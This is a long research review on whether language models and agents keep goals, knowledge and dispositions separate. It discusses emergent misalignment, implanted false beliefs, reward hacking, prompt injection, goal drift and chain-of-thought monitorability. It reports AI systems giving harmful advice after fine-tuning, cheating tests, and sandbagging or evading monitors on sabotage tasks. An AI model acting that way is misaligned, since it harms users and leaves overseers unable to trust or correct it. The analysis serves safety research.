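Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report the best-known experiment on narrow behaviour in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also changed in ways unrelated to code. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman. The same training produced harmful answers about half the time in the more capable GPT-4.1 and hardly any in weaker models. Betley and colleagues first described the effect in a 2025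 preprint and named it emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues used controls to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code didn't make models broadly misaligned, and neither did training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. That model complied with such requests but didn't volunteer harm elsewhere, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused. In the most informative control, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Models trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers infer that the intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

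*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes emergent misalignment to narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs in models without safety training. Betley and colleagues found it in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained. That model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a small web application, which makes the result harder to interpret. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found that fine-tuning on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

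The harmful behaviour also depends on context. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate of harmful answers rose, even in models that had seemed unaffected. They also trained a model to behave badly only when a message contained a trigger word. Both results fit the heuristics view. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so it isn't a clear case of training replacing one objective with another.

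### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. They also produced it through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. The researchers suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

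To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They call the strongest the toxic persona because it is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Its activity rose noticeably even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, too few for the model to give any harmful answers in their tests.

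Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whichever characters would give such answers, and those characters also behave badly in other ways.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that its answers should come from a careful assistant and 1% sure that they should come from a malicious one. The careful assistant puts a flaw in its code 5% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time. After one flawed example, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the malicious assistant to

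$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 14\%,$$

and after two examples it is 72%. But if the user asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation suggests why the same code has such different effects when the request changes.

Researchers can also look for characters without a sparse autoencoder. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains persona vectors, which are sets of numbers for steering a model towards a character trait, computed automatically from a written description of the trait. Researchers can subtract a vector to suppress its trait, or monitor how strongly it is present to detect a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident. Betley and colleagues cite work in which adding or subtracting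 such vectors during and after training changed the amount of emergent misalignment.

### Whether a persona is a goal

The spread from insecure code to advice about husbands is some evidence for a compact variable. Training on one behaviour is likely to change the other if both depend on the same few numbers in the network and changing those numbers is the easiest way for training to produce the code. It would be unlikely to do so if the two behaviours had nothing in common inside the network. The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned.

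But several variables seem to be involved. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire made it give more false answers. Models trained on different kinds of bad data misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern of misbehaviour. The narrow habit of writing insecure code also partly remained after the change in character. At the end of corrective training, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

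A persona is also broader than an objective, which only has to rank outcomes. It includes a tone of voice, a degree of honesty and a set of typical recommendations. Most of the tests used single answers to questions, which can't show whether a model with a toxic persona would compare several plans and choose the most harmful.

Emergent misalignment shows that one disposition can be tied to another, which makes it harder for an engineer to change just one. It is much weaker evidence about whether dispositions are tied to knowledge. To test that, researchers need to change what a model believes.

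### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe implanted false facts. The most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true. A language model then turns the description into about 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model doesn't bring up the fact all the time.

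Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models consistently used the false facts, except for the most absurd ones. An agent with separable knowledge and goals would behave this way, since each model was still trying to complete the task and only its information had changed.

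The beliefs also survived most challenges. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that their recent training had taught them something false, the models mostly kept the belief and often defended it through four rounds of debate. Stating the same claim in a system prompt also changed the models' answers, but they often abandoned the claim under pressure.

Implanted beliefs were more fragile when they were absurd. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. The model seems to have held the belief for one purpose and not for another, so even a belief may not be stored as a single variable. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to find any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes detected most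 of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events.

### Documents about the model itself

A model can also learn facts about its own behaviour. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented news articles, evaluation reports and company messages that described a model with a certain habit, such as promoting itself or caring about animal welfare. On a 100-point scale for how clearly the models showed these habits, the average rose from 25 to 61 for Qwen3-14B and from 27 to 75 for Llama-3.3-70B.

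This result is harder to reconcile with separable parts than the cake example. A person who reads that they are boastful gains a belief about themselves and may even try to boast less, but the models started to behave as described. One explanation is that a language model answers partly by predicting what its character would say, so learning a description of that character also changes its dispositions. If so, beliefs may be clearly distinct from dispositions when they concern cakes, but less so when they concern the model itself.

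Beliefs of this kind don't always work as intended. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with faulty tests and used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing the tests. It learned to cheat almost every time, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, and became more misaligned in other situations. In one test of misalignment, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. When the training prompt added that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well in other situations as models that had never learned to. This technique, called inoculation prompting, relies on the same principle as the request for insecure code for teaching.

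Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same idea as a belief. They trained it on about 56,000 documents arguing that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws, before the reinforcement learning began. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, defended it when challenged and approved of its own cheating. After learning to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across four runs, while those models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five.

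According to the calculation with the two assistants, believing that a careful assistant may cheat should have had the same effect as the prompt. It didn't, so the model's stated beliefs poorly predicted how it would generalise from later training. Jose and Stastny think the documents were too weak to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining, and may have strengthened that link. Documents could create a new link, however. After the model read that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, and then learned to cheat, it gave moral reasons based on consequences much more often.

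The study used one model and one training environment. In one test, the documents alone made the model behave worse, before it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny mention an outside replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

### Locate-and-edit methods

Researchers have also tried to change a fact directly in the weights. They first locate it, often by causal tracing. They scramble the model's representation of the subject, so that it can no longer answer, and then restore the original activations one place at a time to see where this brings back the answer. Then they rewrite the weights at a place that seems important. In a simple version, a layer's weights form a matrix $W$, the subject produces a list of numbers $k$, and $Wk$ is what the layer contributes to the answer. To make the layer contribute $v^*$ instead, the editor uses

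$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

This gives $W'k = v^*$ exactly. For any other input $k'$, the layer's contribution changes in proportion to $k^\top k'$, so it stays the same if $k$ and $k'$ are orthogonal.

This makes the edit precise, which helps explain why it often fails to spread to related questions. A question about a bakery's maintenance budget may produce very different numbers inside the model from a question about cake temperatures, and then the edit won't affect the answer. The model that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome but couldn't name Rome's tower had a similar gap. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, an advanced method of this type, making a separate edit for each claim in their descriptions. It often implanted one aspect of a fact but didn't produce a coherent belief.

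Locating a fact is also a poor guide to editing it. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing did not help predict which layer to edit to replace a fact. They could replace it by changing weights far from where tracing had located it. In one variant of the task, tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer mattered far more. One possible reason is that information passes through many layers, so an edit at any of them can override it. Finding a model's goal may likewise not show where to edit the model to change that goal.

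In 2026, studies that need a model to hold a false belief tend to train it on documents, and researchers are trying to make that method more efficient and less damaging. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to believe whatever fact appeared inside a special tag in its prompt. When asked simple questions about facts it hadn't trained on, the model adopted them as its own knowledge 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. It was still easier to argue out of its beliefs than a model trained on documents about one fact.

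### Effects on unrelated preferences

Nutter and colleagues also tested whether false facts affect a model's preferences. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents supporting five false claims, then asked it to choose between pairs from a fixed list of 500 items. If $P(x \succ y)$ is the fitted probability that it chooses $x$ over $y$, its decisiveness is the average of

$$\left|\,2P(x \succ y) - 1\,\right|$$

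over all the pairs. It is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1 if the model always makes the same choice. The table multiplies it by 100. It also gives the model's ability to tell real things from made-up ones, which is the difference between the average probabilities it gives to each group being real.

| | Belief in false claims | Benchmarks and tool use | Real versus made-up | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
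| Before training | 10 | 79 | 87 | 65 |
| Ordinary document training | 93 | 64 | 67 | 31 |
| Ordinary training, stopped earlier | 84 | 66 | 60 | 33 |
| Grafting | 82 | 78 | 81 | 60 |

Ordinary training on a handful of false claims more than halved the model's decisiveness, weakening preferences unrelated to those claims. If all its preferences were equally strong, it would have gone from choosing its favourite 83% of the time to 65%. The training clearly failed to change the model's knowledge separately from its preferences.

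Grafting avoids most of this damage. Nutter and colleagues train an earlier version of the model, from before anyone made it into an assistant, and record the resulting change in its weights, $\Delta$. They then add that change to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta.$$

The new model believed the false claims nearly as strongly and kept most of its decisiveness. Most of the harm therefore came from how the claims were taught rather than from their content. Nutter and colleagues conclude that what the model learns from the documents is largely independent of what later training changes. This result is some of the best evidence that knowledge and dispositions are partly separable in language models.

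Dispositions were harder to graft. In Llama-3.3-70B, grafted habits scored 43 out of 100, compared with 75 after ordinary training. When Nutter and colleagues grafted a change learned from conversations full of bad medical advice, 0.13% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Tripling the strength of the change raised the rate to 15.8%, similar to the 15.0% from ordinary training. Learning from conversations may explain the weak transfer, since habits learned from documents transferred at normal strength, though less fully.

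### What benchmarks miss

Many dispositions change with little measured loss of knowledge. When Nutter and colleagues gave OLMo-3-32B an animal-welfare habit, nearly all its scores for knowledge and following instructions stayed within the margin of error. The largest exception was a drop of 4.6 points on one benchmark. On its own, this would be good evidence that engineers can change a model's dispositions without changing its knowledge.

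But the same training lowered the final assistant's ability to tell real things from made-up ones by 23 to 30 points, and its decisiveness by 17 to 29 points. In a similar experiment, the probability Qwen3-14B gave that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. For Harry Potter, it rose from 1% to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger likewise found that models trained on documents about a single fact did as well as before on three standard benchmarks but had lost much of their ability to recognise invented names. Those benchmarks cover science, school mathematics and general knowledge, so a model can do well on them while treating things that don't exist as real.

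An average score can also hide damage. If 20 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions depend on baking temperatures, a model that gets all 20 wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points. The choice of tests can matter even more. In another of Nutter and colleagues' experiments, document training left a model's average over four kinds of test unchanged at 38%, but its score on school arithmetic problems, which the average didn't include, fell from 82% to 3%.

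A low benchmark score can also be misleading, because answers depend on dispositions as well as knowledge. The sarcasm feature made GPT-4o give more false answers, but a sarcastic character may still know the truth.

A better test would look at knowledge close to the changed disposition. Researchers could take a model trained to give bad medical advice, show it the same advice attributed to someone else, and ask what would happen to a patient who followed it. If the model correctly predicts the harm, the training changed its disposition and left that knowledge intact. If it predicts that the patient will recover, the two probably changed together, although the researchers would have to rule out that it was just giving another bad answer. To check, they could offer a reward for accurate predictions in the prompt, or train a probe on the original model and use it to read the predicted outcome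 from the retrained model's activations.

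## Agents assembled from separate goal, memory and planning modules

Engineers can also build the separation themselves instead of looking for it inside a trained network. They put a language model inside an ordinary program, called a scaffold, which stores the goal and the agent's memories as separate pieces of text and calls the model to make plans. Anyone with access can then read or replace the goal.

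### One cycle of a language-model agent

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general description of such agents, known as CoALA. It draws on older programs that modelled human thinking with hand-written rules. In one of these, Soar, some rules propose actions, others rank them, and others carry out the best one. Such programs fell out of favour partly because they needed so many rules, but a language model can now propose and rank the actions instead.

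Take an invented travel agent with the goal "Get the user to Edinburgh by noon on Friday as cheaply as possible". One cycle might go like this:

1. **Goal.** The program copies the goal into working memory, which holds the information for the current decision. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to send the goal every time.
2. **Retrieval.** The program searches the agent's long-term memory and adds a note that the coach company's website often fails.
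3. **Proposal.** The model suggests looking into a coach, a train or a flight.
4. **Evaluation.** In a second call, the model rates the three suggestions, and the program picks the coach.
5. **Tool call.** The program turns the model's text into a request to the coach company's website, which returns a price of £18.
6. **Memory update.** The program stores the price, and the next cycle begins.

Early agents often left out some of these steps, so not all of them did their own search. ReAct proposed one action at a time with no separate evaluation, while Tree of Thoughts proposed several, evaluated them and selected one.

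CoALA divides long-term memory into past events, facts and know-how. The know-how includes the program's code and the model's weights, so even in this scheme one module contains everything the network learned in training. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory, but objects that it has no separate rules for updating facts and events. For example, a new coach fare should replace the old one, whereas the memory that a website failed should gradually fade.

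### How planning moved back into the model

Researchers still describe agents as sets of modules. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites a survey that divides agents into perception, cognition, memory, tools and action, and compares the text a model can take in at once to a computer's main memory. But a working agent can have a much simpler scaffold. A commenter on *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, a 2024 post by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, expected companies to prefer a single model that uses tools because it would be cheaper and simpler.

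In coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, the program around the model mainly supplies an instruction and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model calls, and returns the result. The model's output determines when the agent plans, what it looks up and when it stops.

Developers train models for this work with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which can strengthen a useful computation whether or not it appears in a written plan. A commenter on *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents*, another of Herd's posts, thought that models do a lot of work implicitly after such training. The amount is hard to determine because the program records only the text. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* points out that very different motivations can earn the same rewards, so the training also does not settle which motives the model has.

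### The case for safety

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that agents of this type are much easier to align than other AI systems. Its main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues put in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a written backstory that included its goals, kept a list of its experiences, and used a language model to plan its day. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up intending to run in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

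Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think written goals avoid two common failures. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. With a language agent, the researchers could have asked in English for the bricks to be stacked, and the model would not have treated flipping the brick as stacking it.

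The other failure is mistaking a means for an end. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests in levels where keys were scarce, and the agents collected more keys than they needed when keys were plentiful. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a language agent to avoid this if someone told it what keys were for. But in a later test in Arghal and colleagues' grid, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes collected a useless key, although its prompt explained the purpose of keys.

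They also estimated how much language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe from people losing control of an AI system. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of four steps towards such a catastrophe, assuming that people build AI with general human-level abilities:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 10\%.$$

Under modest assumptions, the first three estimates fall to 0.2, 0.49 and 0.2, and the total is about 1.9%. Under stronger assumptions, the total is 0.05%. These figures are meant as illustrations. Most of the reduction depends on the agent actually pursuing the goal in its file and writing down its real plans.

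Herd similarly argues for choosing an agent's goal from concepts it has already learned rather than trying to build the goal up through rewards. Wentworth's retargeting does this too, but engineers must find the concept inside the network, whereas they can give a language agent its goal in a sentence. Herd is more cautious about how far this will work, and thinks people can probably align such agents until they are about as capable and autonomous as a human, after which "it gets really dicey".

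One of his reasons is that the written goal may compete with goals the agent gets from the human text in its pretraining, from fine-tuning, from its own reasoning and from what it learns later. For example, an agent with the goal of protecting people might come to believe that "people" includes AI agents like itself. That belief would change what the agent did to achieve the goal, even though nobody had edited the goal. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* describes a similar risk even for an agent that starts out helpful and honest.

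(A goal that is easy to replace also helps malicious users. Kirk-Giannini shares many of these concerns, but says that the original argument was only about people losing control.)

### One network in every module

The same network usually runs every module, even though diagrams make the modules look independent. It proposes the plans, rates them and summarises the results, so if fine-tuning has given it a toxic persona, that persona can affect every step.

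It can also affect which memories the planner sees. In Smallville, the program retrieved memories according to how recent, important and relevant they were, and the language model judged their importance. Suppose the travel agent adds up three such scores. A note about a delayed coach gets 0.2 for recency, 0.3 for importance and 0.8 for relevance, a total of 1.3, and a note about a delayed train gets 1.5. If a bias against coaches leads the model to rate the coach note's importance at 0.7 instead, its total rises to 1.7 and the program retrieves it first. The planner then reads bad news about coaches, even though no file records that the agent dislikes them.

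Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a stronger version of this worry, in which a future model develops its own goals and promotes them through the plans it writes. They replied that the model wouldn't know its answers were controlling an agent. This reply is no longer convincing, because developers now train models to act as agents, and the prompt often lists the tools.

They also replied that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by leaving notes in memory, where people could read them. This is a better argument, but a model with a stable disposition might not need notes, because it could work out the same plan again at every call. They also suggested having a separate model check each plan, which would help more, provided that model doesn't share the disposition.

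Beliefs and goals can also mix because they reach the network in the same prompt. If the coach company's website contains the sentence "Always book first class", the program will store it as an observation, but the model may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models don't cleanly separate belief, intent and instruction-following. It proposes keeping the agent's beliefs outside the model, with a record of the evidence for each and a filter that can reject poorly supported updates. This would make beliefs easier to check, but the model would still have to interpret them.

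### Losing the goal and losing track of the world

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They note that goal drift is hard to detect because a gradual shift may cause only subtle changes in behaviour.

In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd observed that AutoGPT, an early agent that broke a user's goal into subgoals, often got stuck in loops or sidetracked. He suggested putting the main goal back into the prompt regularly. Even rare mistakes become likely over a long task. If an agent had a 0.5% chance at each step of mistaking a subgoal for its goal, it would have an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 40 steps and a 63% chance in 200.

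An agent can also go wrong because its beliefs are out of date. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested this in three simulated tasks: moving objects between rooms, getting through doors with keys and switches, and using tools in the right order. The model read a written record of the world and chose an action in one call, then updated the record in another. The simulator tracked the true state, so Song and Cai could check the record against it at every step.

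In the task with objects, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had 5 rooms, containers and items in total to track, and never when it had 20 or more. Independent mistakes would not explain such a steep drop, because an agent that tracked 5 things correctly 97% of the time would then track 20 correctly about $0.97^4 = 89\%$ of the time. The larger puzzles may also be harder in other ways. In a finer test, the drop came at about 14 things for Haiku and between 10 and 19 for three other models.

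Song and Cai then looked at failed runs near the drop. They counted the record as lost once its agreement with the true state, averaged over several steps, fell below half. The record was lost before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of runs, at the same step in 22% to 26%, and afterwards in at most 3%. The loss typically came two steps before the invalid action.

These agents were trying to act sensibly, but their notes no longer matched the world. An observer could easily mistake this for goal drift. The study used small or older models, and Song and Cai chose the object task for their main tests partly because success on it had dropped sharply in a pilot. Outside a simulation, engineers usually have no true state to compare with the record, so they could read every entry and still miss the error.

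### Whether written plans show what drives the agent

A plan can affect an action without revealing the reasons for it. Reasoning text transplanted from another decision strongly influenced GPT-OSS-20B's moves. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer because the prompt hinted at it, without mentioning the hint. In such cases, the written argument might well lead to the answer but omit why the model made that argument.

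Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't very worried, because GPT-4 didn't make this mistake when they tried similar prompts, and because a scaffold's prompts wouldn't contain such hints. But an agent's prompt soon fills with web pages, messages and its own old notes, any of which might contain a hint like this.

Newer models can also conceal more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"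 has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as saying monitorability was significantly lower across most output lengths.

OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules, and was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less.

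The tests show that Astra can hide its aims when told to, but not that it does so in ordinary work. The ability alone is a serious problem for an agent whose safety depends on people reading its plans.

Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers several times and so can do more work before producing any text. The safety experts in the article feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor.

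### Changing only the goal

The travel agent's goal is easy to test. Suppose an engineer changes only the goal, from "as cheaply as possible" to "as quickly as possible". The coach costs £18 and takes nine hours, while the train costs £95 and takes four and a half.

| Behaviour | What should happen | What a departure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of ticket | Changes from coach to train | Something outweighs the new goal |
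| What the agent looks up | More journey times, fewer discounts | It follows a routine whatever the goal |
| Prices and times it records | Stay the same | The goal affects its beliefs |
| Mistakes on the booking site | Stay equally rare | Its skill depended on the old goal |
| Asking the user before paying | Stays the same | The habit depended on the old wording |
| Joining a loyalty scheme nobody mentioned | Happens under neither goal | Something else also steers it |

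If the agent still books the coach in 30 out of 100 trials, the engineer can empty its memory and try again. A note such as "the user always wants the cheapest ticket" would count as a belief about the user, but it could work as a second goal. If the number of coach bookings falls only to 28, the notes had little effect. The engineer can then keep all the files and replace the network. If the new network books the coach only twice, the cause probably lies in the first network, which may have learned to save money or may have misunderstood the instruction. Engineers can't separate these causes so easily when goals, memory and planning are all inside one network.

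Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a network that follows instructions only to gain approval, or obeys whenever it expects somebody to check, would also switch to the train. The scaffold guarantees that engineers can read the goal text and replace it for the next call, but not that the network chooses its plans to achieve that goal, or that it will keep doing so when disobedience would better serve some other aim.

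## Which alignment proposals need a separable objective

Some alignment proposals work only if something inside the network sets its objective. That is a much stronger requirement than having a goal in a language agent's files, which an engineer can replace without knowing how the network will use it. Other proposals need a world model that people can consult separately from any goal. Several would work much the same way on a network with no separate parts.

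### Outer and inner alignment

Retargeting depends most directly on a separable objective. If an agent is a bundle of heuristics, an edit might have only a local effect, though engineers might still be able to make limited changes, such as sending the maze-solving network to a different part of the maze.

The division into outer and inner alignment also assumes that the network contains an objective. Outer alignment concerns the choice of training score, and inner alignment concerns whether the network's own objective matches that score. The household robot tidies when it sees dirty cups and otherwise prefers company. Its designers might have rewarded it for a tidy house, but it has no fixed ranking of outcomes to compare with that reward. They can instead check how often it tidies when it should.

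*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) criticises dividing alignment into inner and outer problems as a plan for building safe systems. Turner quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who describes the plan as first developing an objective that captures what people want well enough, then building a system that has internalised this objective and doesn't optimise for anything else.

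Turner's main objection is that an agent built this way would care about getting high grades rather than about what its designers want. Suppose designers want diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and train an agent to want high grades. One plan would produce 100 diamonds and get a grade of 100. Another would produce none, but its description fools the grader into giving it 1,000. The agent picks the second plan. Turner is 95% confident that any grader of this kind can be fooled, because there are so many possible plans and the agent is so good at searching them. The designers would therefore be trying to make a grader that can't be tricked while building a very intelligent system motivated to trick it. He would rather train the agent to care about diamonds.

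An agent that cares about diamonds still has to estimate how many each plan will produce, and if it compares enough plans, it will tend to pick one it has overestimated. Turner's distinction therefore doesn't remove the problem, but it does reduce it, because this agent has a reason to check its estimates, whereas an agent that wants high grades gains from the grader's mistakes.

Turner also argues that the training score doesn't have to resemble the goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to trigger his brain's reward system, even though past rewards helped to form his values. Turner concludes that human values came from failures of inner alignment, and that trying to eliminate such failures rules out the only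 known way of producing values like ours.

That conclusion is too strong. People judge the result by the values they ended up with, so naturally they approve of it. The example shows that good values can differ from what the reward system rewards, but not that a different system with a different reward would also end up with good values. One commenter accepted most of Turner's account but concluded that if a training score shapes a network only indirectly, designers have less control over the result than they thought. Turner considers predicting how training will generalise to be the main unsolved problem.

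### A version without an inner objective

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the two terms, has conceded part of this. In a passage Turner quotes, he says their biggest mistake was to assume that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned training score and then a model that optimises for it.

Hubinger also gave Turner a looser definition, which they discussed using the example of an agent that solves mazes to reach gold coins. A person watches through one-way glass and rewards the agent whenever it seems to have reached a coin fairly. Training succeeds if the agent ends up going for gold coins and ignoring silver coins and other yellow things. The agent could in principle fool the person by putting a convincing video screen behind the glass, but that matters less if it wants coins and not rewards. Hubinger still expected designers to need more varied rewards in practice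 to rule out silver coins. Turner thought this looser definition was compatible with some forms of shard theory.

The best defence of the division between outer and inner alignment is a later restatement in which neither problem requires the network to store an objective. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well in situations nobody can check.

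This version keeps the distinction useful in practice, because the two problems need different remedies. If an agent learned to approach red things because every door in its training was red, it needs training with doors of other colours. More careful grading won't help, since the grades were already correct. If the overseers rewarded the wrong things because they couldn't understand what the agent was doing, more varied mazes won't help, because they would reward the wrong things there too. Both failures can happen to a bundle of heuristics, but researchers lose a clear standard of success because they no longer have two objectives to compare.

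### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a network to report information it has learned when people can't check the answer. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the problem in 2021. Suppose a network predicts what a museum's security camera will show. A thief steals a painting and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The network correctly predicts that the picture on the screen won't change, and it may do so because it has inferred that the painting is gone.

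Researchers could train a second network, called a reporter, to read the first network's activations and answer questions such as "Is the painting still there?", using cases where they already knew the answer. An honest reporter would translate the first network's information about what happened, but training could instead produce one that works out what a person watching the screen would believe. Both would give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training wouldn't favour the honest one. They would differ only after a theft that people can't detect, which is when researchers most need an honest answer.

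This proposal depends on a separable world model but not on a separable goal. Researchers have to find the world model in a network that nobody built to contain one. If the network predicts the screen with many local rules, it may not represent the painting's location at all. It may also use a representation of the location for some purposes and not for others, like the model that calculated with a false law of gravity but could identify the law as false. A reporter could still be useful for facts that researchers have checked by intervening on the network.

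### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a powerful predictor with no goals. This Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it in research. It could also act as a guardrail, estimating how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

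The system would not rely on its favourite theory alone. Given data $D$ and a proposed action $a$, it would average over theories $T$:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, T).$$

Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a probability of 10% and implies a 20% chance. The probability-weighted average is about 2.1%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action, even though the risk under the more probable theory is below that limit.

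The design includes this separation, because the system estimates the risk and people decide how much to accept. But neural networks would do the predicting, so the designers also have to prevent goals from forming inside them. Bengio and colleagues suggest a training objective that doesn't depend on how the system's answers affect the world. They would also ask the system about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. Otherwise its election forecast might change the result, and a system that somehow acquired the goal of forecasting accurately could exploit this to make its forecasts come true.

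Some evidence suggests that training on prediction alone doesn't produce goals. Hubinger put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone at 5–10% in early 2024, and lowered it to 1–5% in 2025 because models had remained predictors as they grew. He thinks this could still change.

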